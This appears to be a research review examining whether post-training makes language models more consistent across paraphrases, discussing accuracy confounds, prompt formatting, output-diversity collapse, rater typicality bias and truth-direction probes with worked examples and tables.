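A model can become more consistent across paraphrases simply by getting more questions right. Two correct answers to the same question always agree, whereas two wrong ones may not. Suppose a model has accuracy a under each of two wordings, its errors under the two wordings are independent, and there are k equally likely wrong answers. Then

*chance that the answers agree = a² + (1 − a)² ÷ k*

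If each question has three wrong options, a model with 70% accuracy gives matching answers to two questions with the same meaning 52% of the time, and a model with 90% accuracy does so 81% of the time. The second model scores higher because it answers more questions correctly, not because it is better at recognising that two questions mean the same thing.

Errors in real models are far from independent. On ParaRel, LLaMA-7B was right 71.8% of the time, which would give an agreement of only slightly more than 50% under this formula, but its actual consistency was 81.9%. A more realistic estimate of the effect of accuracy can use the results of Hase and colleagues, whose small networks gave consistent answers 91.8% of the time when their original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed fixed, each extra percentage point of accuracy would add about 0.3 points to consistency.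 Applying this to the ParaRel results of Fierro and colleagues gives:

| Change after instruction tuning (points) | Accuracy | Consistency expected from accuracy | Actual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, average of ten versions | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| T5-XL | +6.9 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| Falcon-7B | −8.5 | −2.6 | −4.0 |

This estimate is rough because the rates come from different models and questions, but it suggests that changes in accuracy account for about half of T5's gain, most of Falcon's loss and very little of LLaMA's gain. LLaMA's small gain is therefore better evidence than T5's larger one that instruction tuning itself affects consistency.

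The effect could be bigger on MMLU, where instruction tuning raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 31.1% to 41.8%. The OpenAssistant version improved least in accuracy and had the largest remaining spread. At accuracies this low, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

Reporting consistency separately for questions that both models get right and questions that both get wrong can reduce the problem. The wrong answers are particularly useful because, if post-training increases agreement among them, better accuracy can't explain the increase. A model with a settled false belief that ABC aired *Seinfeld* should name ABC under every wording, while one that is guessing might name ABC, CBS and Fox. However, a stronger habit of giving one default answer could also increase agreement.

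### How the prompt can favour one version

Small changes in a prompt can prevent a base model from giving a usable answer. Shu and colleagues normally ended their prompts with "Answer:" followed by a line break, and both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B always gave a valid yes-or-no answer. When they replaced the line break with a single space, the chat version still always gave a valid answer, but the base model never did. The change affected whether the base model produced "yes" or "no" as its next token, not its beliefs about the 693 statements.

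Shu and colleagues also measured how often a model's answer stayed the same when they changed such details:

| Answers that stayed the same (%) | 7B, base | 7B, chat | 13B, base | 13B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single space after "Answer:" | 0 | 77 | 0 | 84 |
| "Response:" instead of "Answer:" | 17 | 67 | 54 | 83 |
| Sections separated by a space | 75 | 77 | 55 | 89 |
| Sections separated by two slashes | 89 | 66 | 33 | 83 |
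| Sections separated by three hash signs | 48 | 85 | 82 | 95 |

Invalid answers explain the 13-billion-parameter base model's zeros in the first row, but not the rest of its results. It gave valid answers to every prompt in the other four rows, but the chat version was still more stable in all four. The 7-billion-parameter chat version was also more stable than its base model, except when slashes separated the sections. These results agree fairly well with the template results from Chatterjee and colleagues.

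A model can be stable in this way without having a coherent set of opinions. Shu and colleagues point out that a model that always agrees will appear consistent when the format changes. BLOOMZ-1B1, for example, gave much the same answer whether they asked for "yes or no" or "true or false", but did badly when they negated the statement. The Llama 2 chat models show a milder version of this pattern, with fairly stable answers across formats but poor consistency under negation. Uniform surface behavior would explain this better than unified beliefs would.

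The prompt can also disadvantage the post-trained model. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight pairs with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters, including some more recent models. They didn't measure consistency. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct. On grade-school mathematics, instruction-tuned models did much worse without worked examples than with eight of them:

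| Problems solved (%) | Base, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 67.0 | 97.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 67.6 | 95.8 |

Differences in sampling may explain at least part of why the instruction-tuned models seem much more dependent on the prompt than the base models. The base models started each attempt with a different likely first token, which gave them 20 distinct solutions. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so their 20 attempts were probably almost identical. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 99% of the time, but only 20% of the time if all 20 attempts are identical.

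The tuned models also had to write their answers in a structured data format, while a separate small model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and decoding may affect their findings, and leave the use of identical sampling methods to future work. Their results show that a base model can solve many problems when it gets varied attempts, but not that instruction tuning made the models' reasoning less consistent.

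They also tested tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters mathematics problems so that a familiar method no longer works. One automatic grader scored Qwen3 14B at 78.0% on the original problems and 39.8% on the altered ones, while another scored it at 84.4% and 68.1%. Since there are no corresponding scores for the base models, we can't tell whether instruction tuning made the drop larger or smaller. The altered problems also aren't paraphrases, so a model that fails one hasn't necessarily contradicted its earlier answer.

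### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Any single prompt will suit either the base or the post-trained version better, so researchers may give each version its own, but then the prompt changes along with the model. Fierro and colleagues did this because they thought LLaMA would handle instructions poorly. They gave LLaMA sentences to complete, sometimes after an opening such as "Everyone knows that", and sent the tuned versions a chat message asking them to finish the sentence. Moore and colleagues also gave their base models a worked example to help them answer.

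Researchers can separate the two effects by testing each model with both kinds of prompt. The following consistency scores are invented, but they show why this matters:

| Consistency (%) | Unfinished sentence | Chat message |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 55 |
| Post-trained model | 78 | 84 |

Post-training seems to raise the consistency score by 29 points when the prompts are chat messages and lower it by 2 when they are unfinished sentences. Comparing each model's best score gives a gain of 4. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is relevant to someone building a chatbot, while the last is closer to a measure of how consistent the models' beliefs are, provided that the researchers tried equally hard to find a good prompt for each model. They should also choose those prompts using separate questions, because picking the best of many prompts on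 the test itself would inflate the scores.

The base and post-trained models should receive the same number of worked examples, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. If the post-trained model still scores higher on consistency across many prompts, post-training has probably changed more than the answer format. Comparing Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints could then show which stage of training was responsible.

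Scores depend on the wording of the answers as well as the questions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines multiple-choice tests that score each option by the probability a model assigns to its text. An awkwardly worded correct answer can lose to a natural-sounding wrong one even if the model has learned the fact. The paper therefore scores several paraphrases of each option and uses the highest score. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points on tests of large open models, so a fair test has to paraphrase the wrong options too. Post-training could also change a model's scores relative to its base model by changing which phrasings it assigns high probability, without changing its factual knowledge.

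The test wordings should also be new to both models. Otherwise, a post-trained model that was trained on many versions of the test's instructions could look more consistent than it would be with unfamiliar wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) trained models to rank search results and then tested them with ten paraphrased instructions, none identical to those used in training. Before this training, the smaller Qwen3 models' performance varied substantially from one instruction to another. The effect of training also depended on the instructions it used.

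Researchers also have to check that the paraphrases mean the same thing. Moore and colleagues read 657 English paraphrases of controversial questions and removed three that subtly changed the meaning. The people they asked to judge sets of paraphrases in German, Chinese and Japanese considered only 69% of the sets equivalent. A model that answers differently when the meaning changes may be more sensitive to the meaning than one that always gives the same answer.

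Researchers should report invalid answers and refusals separately. In the example with a space after "Answer:", counting every invalid answer as a contradiction makes the base model look completely inconsistent, while leaving those answers out removes all the data for that prompt. Researchers should also publish each model's top answers and probabilities, so that readers can see whether the model's answer changed and how strongly it favored each option.

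## How far lower output diversity explains higher consistency

Lower output diversity can explain a large rise in consistency when researchers compare randomly sampled answers to two wordings of a question, but it can't explain a rise when they compare the most probable answer to each wording. This follows from the formula for the probability that two sampled answers match, Σ p₁(y) × p₂(y), where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the two wordings.

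### Sharpening the answers to two wordings

To isolate the effect of lower diversity, suppose post-training only raises every probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to add up to one. This makes the most likely answers more likely but keeps all answers in the same order. For one-word answers, it is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.2. If the base model answers NBC 60% of the time and ABC 40%, the fifth powers are 0.078 and 0.010, and rescaling them raises NBC's share to 88%.

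| Probability of NBC under each wording | After sharpening | Sampled agreement before | Sampled agreement after | Do the top answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.88 and 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.68 | yes, before and after |
| 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.32 | no, before and after |

With only two possible answers, the formula becomes

*agreement = ½ + 2 × (p₁ − ½) × (p₂ − ½)*

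Sharpening pushes p₁ and p₂ further from one half but never moves either across it. Agreement therefore rises if it was above 50% and falls if it was below.

Suppose 80% of the questions in a test resemble the top row and 20% resemble the bottom row. Sharpening raises the average sampled agreement from 51% to 61%. Stronger sharpening would bring it close to 80%, which is how often the base model's top answers already agreed. A researcher who relied on samples could therefore report a gain of almost 30 points even though the model's top answer hadn't changed on any question.

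ParaRel compares top answers, so sharpening can't have produced the small gains Fierro and colleagues found on it. Chatterjee and colleagues measured differences in log-probability, which sharpening tends to magnify. In the top row of the table, the difference for NBC grows from 0.09 to 0.19. Sharpening may therefore account for some of the extra sensitivity to paraphrase they found in post-trained models.

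Lowering output diversity can change a model's most common answer when researchers group replies by meaning. Suppose a base model replies "NBC" 30% of the time, "It was NBC" 25% of the time and "ABC" 45% of the time. Most samples name NBC, but the most probable single reply is "ABC". Raising the probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 increases the share of "ABC" to 84%. A researcher who takes the most probable reply sees no change, while one who counts which network the samples name most often sees the answer change from NBC to ABC. This is more likely to matter for long answers, which can express the same claim in many ways.

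Researchers can control for sharpening by also measuring the probability that two samples from the same wording agree, as Skobelev and colleagues did. The inverse of this probability is the effective number of answers the model chooses between. For a 60–40 split, the probability is 0.52, equivalent to 1.9 equally likely answers. After sharpening, the probability is 0.79, equivalent to 1.3 answers. Researchers could also lower the base model's temperature until its samples for one wording agree as often as the post-trained model's do, and then compare agreement across wordings. Any gain in agreement that remains must have a cause other than sharpening.

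### A bias towards one default answer

Post-training can also give a model a stronger habit of saying "yes", or of giving some other default answer. This can raise paraphrase consistency even when researchers compare top answers. The difference is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

*log-odds after training = γ × log-odds before training + b*

Sharpening is the multiplier γ, which is positive, so it can't change the sign and turn a "no" into a "yes". The default bias can do this because it is an added constant, b.

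Suppose a base model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.60 under one wording of a claim, 0.45 under another, and 0.40 when asked about the claim's negation. Setting b to 1 and leaving γ at 1 raises these to 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64. "Yes" is now the more likely answer to both wordings, so paraphrase consistency has improved, but it is also the more likely answer to the negation, which contradicts the answer to the claim. A model that always outputs "yes" scores 100% on paraphrases and 0% on negations.

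BLOOMZ-1B1, which Shu and colleagues found to be stable across answer formats but poor at negation, may be a real example of a model that falls back on a default answer. On factual questions, a model could default to the most common answer for a relation, such as the same network for every show. This would usually reduce accuracy, but the tuned versions of LLaMA in Fierro and colleagues' study were slightly more accurate on average than the original. Default answers are therefore probably not the main reason the tuned versions were more consistent, although they could contribute on questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

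### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that some of the sharpening comes from the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge easily read claims as more truthful. Raters may therefore prefer the more typical of two equally good responses, which the paper calls typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and describe the reward as

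*reward = true usefulness + α × log π_base(y|x)*

An α above zero means that raters favour typical text. The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They are based on whether the more typical response was rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

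Putting this reward into the KL-penalised solution gives

*π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ × exp(β × true usefulness), where γ = 1 + α × β*

A larger β again means a weaker penalty. When several responses are equally useful, the second factor cancels, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. This is the same operation as in the *Seinfeld* example. With α at 0.57, a β of about 7 would give the fifth power. That figure is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Their data are good evidence that typicality bias exists, but not of how much sharpening it causes.

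Like the feedback loop Sinha and colleagues describe, typicality bias affects factual answers most when raters can't tell which answer is right. The responses in each pair were equally correct, so the study doesn't show whether raters also prefer a familiar false answer to an unfamiliar correct one. If they do, post-training could make a model repeat common misconceptions more consistently.

### How much diversity a prompt can recover

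Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a way to recover diversity without more training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a model that has lost diversity gives the most typical response to any request, and that when the request is for a distribution, this response is a varied set of answers.

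They tested this on the Tülu 3 models, which come with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. The 70-billion-parameter models continued poems, and the researchers scored diversity by how much the embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of different samples differed. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, diversity fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO, whereas with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30%. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained about 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary prompt.

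The stated probabilities may not account for most of the increase in diversity. In a human study, raters scored the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4. Ordinary prompts scored 1.83, asking for five jokes scored 2.93, and adding probabilities raised this only to 3.01. For poems, adding probabilities made a bigger difference, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39, compared with 1.90 for ordinary prompts.

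Verbalized sampling also produced a wider range of correct answers across 40 factual questions that each have many correct answers, and nearly all the answers remained correct. For example, when Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over states, its average stated probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset.

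*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models can describe and what they produce. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the top option's log-odds were above 14, or more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve the log-odds but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

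These results show that a model can retain information about answers it almost never gives when asked directly. They are weaker evidence about conflicting beliefs, because California and Texas are both correct answers to the request. A model that writes five answers in one reply also has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. If it lists ABC as a possible answer to the *Seinfeld* question, it may just be listing well-known networks.

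### Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity across 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses at the same temperature, removed any written-out reasoning and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers.

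| Change in diversity (% of the base model's) | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended up with similar diversity but lost most of it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's instruction data consisted of about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the range of sources. Instruct's instruction tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the −38 in the table combines that loss with a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect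 the effect of retraining a collapsed model. The two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, even though they were trained without a KL penalty to preserve it. This is evidence against the claim that training on reward inevitably causes collapse. However, these models solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, so their training may not have gone far enough to concentrate their answers. Diversity also depended on the type of reward, with models rewarded for following instructions keeping 99% of the base model's diversity and models rewarded for passing code tests keeping 88%.

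Karouzos and colleagues also estimated the effective number of different responses per prompt, which fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. If the responses were equally likely and wording had no effect, the chance that two sampled responses agree would rise from about 29% to 56%. This calculation is rough because the estimate includes stories and other long texts, but it suggests that lower diversity alone could greatly increase sample-based consistency scores.

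On the story-writing task, Think's score for variety of vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A consistency test that checks for identical text would therefore miss much of the loss of diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning caused the narrowing by starting Think's replies with an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the six tasks with checkable answers, but the diversity of the final answers hardly changed on most tasks. They conclude that training built the narrowing into the model's weights. However, Think wasn't trained to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the test may not show how it would behave if it had been.

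The embedding measure may also miss important differences between answers, since two solutions can look very similar and still end in different numbers. On GSM8K, embedding diversity was the same with and without reasoning, but a separate measure of logical differences rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when Think couldn't reason. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this rise as a greater variety of wrong answers. Reasoning therefore probably makes Think's mathematical answers agree more often.

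### Fewer errors and narrower correct answers

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer errors or because its correct responses become more alike. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the fall in diversity both for all responses and for correct responses only.

| Task | Share of the fall that also appears among correct responses |
|---|---|
| IFEval: instructions with checkable constraints | 83% |
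| Mathematics, three sets of problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP: short programming problems | 38% |
| HumanEval: programming problems | less than 10% |

The programming figures depend on the measure of similarity. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, Think's solutions were quite uniform.

Removing errors makes a model's answers to a mathematics problem more consistent, because correct solutions all end in the same number. This could happen under any of the three views. Making correct solutions more similar to each other changes their methods or explanations, but not whether their answers agree.

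Majority voting gives some idea of what sharpening alone can achieve. Keeping the most frequent of 16 answers to a question amounts to extreme sharpening of the final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%, which is also Instruct's accuracy with a single answer. Much of Instruct's improvement on these problems could therefore come from more reliably giving the answers that the base model already favoured. Think reached 93%, so sharpening doesn't explain all of its improvement. Voting raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because its answers to a question were nearly always the same.

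On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the models converged on the misconceptions the questions were designed to expose, and that lower diversity amplifies such errors. But accuracy also fell for models that had kept most of their diversity, so the misconceptions were probably common answers before post-training. Sharpening would make a model repeat them more consistently.

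### Contradictory answers in similar language

The most relevant result for beliefs comes from PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. Think's embedding diversity on PRISM was 78% lower than the base model's, but its responses still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with a classifier that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another:

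*logical diversity = 1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]*

A score of 0 means the responses all imply one another. A score of 1 means implication and contradiction are equally common, and a higher score means contradiction is more common. On PRISM, the Think model scored above 1 and the Instruct model scored below 1.

An embedding reflects topic and style as well as the claim a text makes. "The death penalty deters crime" and "The death penalty does not deter crime" are very similar sentences with opposite meanings. If Think's responses followed this pattern, they would be uniform only on the surface, as similar essays that reach different conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of opinions or incoherence.

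The score may also overstate the number of contradictions. The classifier learned from single sentences, so the researchers compared the first sentences of two responses, then the second sentences, and so on. Two balanced essays could appear to contradict each other just because one starts with the arguments in favour and the other with the arguments against. Stories also scored above 1, at 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, although two different plots don't express conflicting beliefs. A better test would identify each response's overall position. The result also concerns repeated samples for the same prompt, so it doesn't show how Think responds to paraphrases.

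### Whether one long answer replaces several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, explain the loss of diversity more favourably. They argue that a post-trained model often combines in one answer the useful points that a base model spreads across several. For example, a base model asked how to manage time better might suggest a calendar in one sample and fewer meetings in another, while its chat version suggests both every time. The chat model's samples would be more alike without the user losing any advice.

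They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and with the base model given URIAL, a fixed prompt that Lin and colleagues designed to make a base model act as an assistant. They used questions from ConflictingQA, which covers controversial topics, and a selection of open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset. They measured the similarity of two samples by the share of words they had in common.

| | Similarity, ConflictingQA | Average words | Similarity, LIMA questions | Average words |
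|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base with URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |

GPT-4 then rated how helpful each base response was and checked whether a chat response to the same question covered everything in it. When the chat response left something out, GPT-4 had usually rated the base response unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training removed little useful information. However, if GPT-4 rates unusual views or a less assistant-like style as unhelpful, this method will understate what post-training removed.

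When responses to the ConflictingQA questions were classified as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", most base model responses took one side, whereas the chat model answered "both" much more often and took the same position more consistently across samples. URIAL also made the base model more consistent, which supports the view that post-training mainly changes how a model expresses what it has learned.

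Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. They gave it similar questions, the chat model's answers to those questions, and a summary of the answer it was supposed to match. On the LIMA questions, the closest of five attempts had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat answer, while two chat answers had an average similarity of 0.34. This shows that the base model can write such answers, but the summary already contained much of the content, and the comparison is between the best of five attempts and an average.

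Combining answers can't explain all the loss of diversity. A reply that names one US state can't combine several, yet the models Zhang and colleagues tested still repeated California and Texas. Combining answers also can't explain better agreement on a question with one correct answer, since "NBC or ABC" would be a hedge. Karouzos and colleagues say their results support both sides to degrees that vary by task, because only some of the lost diversity consisted of errors. But their measure doesn't directly test Lake and colleagues' claim. Two long answers that cover all the same viewpoints will have similar embeddings, so the measure would record a loss of diversity even if no information had disappeared.

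The shift to "both" could also raise consistency scores without giving the model a clearer opinion, much as "there is no one answer" did for the question about bugs. The reply may reflect a belief that the evidence is mixed, or the model may have learned to give it to any controversial question. Asking for a probability under several wordings could help distinguish the two. If the model believes the evidence is evenly balanced, its answers should stay close to 50%.

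### Training on one side of a disagreement

Narrowing can also affect what a model does when someone explicitly asks for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied this by training models to favour one side of a disagreement about values. Each question described an everyday decision and offered two reasonable actions, such as one favouring individual choice and one favouring the group. The questions covered six such contrasts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, for 12 runs per model. They used instruction tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

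They then tested three things on new questions:

- which action the model chose when the prompt didn't mention a perspective;
- whether it chose the action that fitted a perspective when told to adopt it;
- whether it could recognise which action expressed a given perspective.

With instruction tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they became worse at adopting the opposing perspective and at recognising it. RLHF and DPO had similar effects, and weaker KL penalties also made the models harder to steer. The trained models might therefore score well on paraphrase consistency partly because they gave the trained side's answer even when the question called for the other side's.

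Dierking and colleagues distinguish between a model that can't identify the requested view and one that identifies it but refuses to adopt it. Most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model also failed to identify the right action. They therefore attribute only a small share of the failures to refusal.

However, the recognition scores suggest that many of these failures may come from a habit of choosing the trained action. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both perspectives to the right actions, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The final Llama 3.1 models scored close to zero, most likely because they chose the trained action whichever perspective the question described. This resembles the model that always answers "yes", and it doesn't show that training had erased the models' understanding of the other perspective.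 Some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still write arguments for it, although this ability declined with further training.

Dierking and colleagues gave the final Llama 3.1 models a small amount of training on correctly answered recognition questions for both sides. Recognition rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. Steerability, the ability to adopt either perspective on request, also rose, even though the training included no instructions to adopt one. On neutral questions, the models mostly kept the preference they had learned earlier. This quick recovery also suggests that the models had retained much of the relevant knowledge. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so the models may partly have learned to handle that format. They don't claim to have shown that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

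The experiment doesn't compare ordinary base and post-trained models. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, was already post-trained, and developers normally train on many goals at once. However, Dierking and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sorensen and colleagues that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks.

They also propose a way to preserve diversity during training. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. The best solution has the form

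*P(perspective) ∝ P_RLHF(perspective)^(1 − a) × target(perspective)^a*

Here P_RLHF is how often the perspective would appear after ordinary RLHF, and a, between 0 and 1, reflects the strength of the new penalty. If RLHF alone would produce a 98–2 split and the target is 50–50, setting a to 0.5 gives 87.5–12.5. The relative probabilities of responses within each perspective stay the same as under RLHF.

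Dierking and colleagues apply the target to the average over many prompts, so the model doesn't have to vary its position when someone repeats a question. It could meet the target by taking one side on some questions and the other side on others. It could also meet it by changing sides between paraphrases, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether two prompts ask the same thing. They tested the method in only two preliminary settings, but researchers could use it to help determine how much consistency depends on diversity, by training otherwise similar models towards different targets and comparing their top answers to paraphrases and negations.

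## Whether internal representations of truth become more coherent

Base models already represent truth in a way that works across several subjects, and post-training largely preserves this representation. In most matched comparisons, the representation is somewhat more stable after instruction tuning, in that it changes less when the model reads another statement first. But these findings come from probes, which can detect information about what is true without showing what the model believes. None of the comparisons directly measured whether a model's representations of a claim and its negation become more compatible.

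### From activations to a truth judgement

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, researchers collect the activations for many statements that they know to be true or false and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. A simple method is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. The result is a truth direction, t. For a new statement with activations h, the probe gives

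*probability of "true" = σ(h · t)*

Here h · t means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products, and σ converts the total into a probability.

Suppose each statement had only two activations, averaging (1, 0.2) for true statements and (−1, −0.2) for false ones. The truth direction would be (2, 0.4). If "*Seinfeld* originally aired on NBC" had activations of (0.5, 1), the total would be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, which σ converts to a probability of 0.80. Real models have thousands of activations per token, so a probe can find many more patterns.

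### Reading truth without reading belief

A probe is trained on labels that record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes. Suppose a model wrongly believes that ABC aired *Seinfeld* and gives that answer every time, but its activations still contain a trace of the correct association with NBC. The probe will score better if it uses that trace, and it will then classify the NBC claim as true. Joshi and colleagues showed that this can happen in arithmetic networks they trained, where probes could recover the true answer even when the network was about to give the false one.

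Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, calibrate their probes against correct labels, so that about 80% of the statements assigned a probability of 0.8 should be true. They caution that calibration doesn't make these probabilities the model's own degrees of belief, and treat them only as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim.

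*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews several criticisms of probes trained without labels, as in contrast-consistent search (CCS). Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe CCS finds, there is an arbitrary probe that meets the training objective equally well. They also found that unsupervised probes fail when truth isn't the most salient feature of the data. A probe might instead track, for example, what someone mentioned in the text believes. CCS is also a poor way to test whether a model is coherent under negation, because its training objective rewards the probe for that kind of coherence.

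Probes trained on labeled data can also pick up irrelevant features. Schouten and colleagues cite one that correlated with sentence length and word frequency. If a probe works better on a post-trained model than on its base version, the model's beliefs may have become more coherent, or information about truth may just have become easier to extract. Changing the representation and checking whether the model's answers also change is therefore more informative. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard "use".

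### The truth direction before and after post-training

Du ran both kinds of test on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with only instruction tuning, and Meta's fully post-trained Instruct version. Each prompt contained two true and two false statements with the correct verdicts, followed by a new statement to classify. Du calculated truth directions from the activations at the end of the prompt, trained each probe on five subjects, and tested it on a sixth.

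| Accuracy on the subject left out of training (%) | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

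The base model's probe worked about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe did. The largest difference was 3.8 percentage points, in favour of the base probe. On the version with only instruction tuning, the difference was at most 2.2 points. Du found similar results with Mistral 7B.

The base probe also averaged 93.2% accuracy on the Instruct model, compared with 89.5% on the base model. Post-training may therefore have separated true and false statements more cleanly along a direction that already existed. But about two-thirds of the improvement came from statements about city locations, so the effect may not be general.

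Du then added the truth direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, to try to reverse the model's verdicts. For false statements, the measure of success was

*intervention effect = (D after − D before) ÷ (1 − D before)*

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If the intervention raises D from −0.6 to 0.8, it has achieved 1.4 of a possible 1.6, an effect of 0.88. In the Instruct model, its own direction had effects of between 0.62 and 0.88 across the six subjects, and the base model's direction had effects of between 0.66 and 0.90. The base direction also had effects of between 0.61 and 0.83 in the base model itself. So the truth direction could already control the base model's answers, at least when four examples made the task clear.

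Post-training can greatly change the direction for a given behaviour, as it did for refusal, which makes the similarity of the truth directions more impressive. When Du added the Instruct model's own refusal direction, the model refused all the harmless requests in the test. It refused only 8% of them when Du added the base model's refusal direction instead.

In another experiment, Du took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied activations from the true statement into a model processing the false one. If the copied activations carry the relevant knowledge, the model should move towards answering "TRUE". Copying from the base model to the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du concludes that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after post-training,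 but that the post-trained model also develops new ones that the base model can't use.

These results are strong evidence that a truth direction survives post-training, but weaker evidence that it represents a belief. Du measured it just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so it may partly represent the coming word rather than a judgement about the statement. The base and post-trained models had read the same four examples and were about to choose between the same two words, so they could easily share a direction that represents the answer word. The six subjects in the table also don't include the sets of negated statements that Du used in other experiments. A model could have the same truth direction before and after post-training and still judge a claim and its negation inconsistently both times.

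### How the truth direction responds to context

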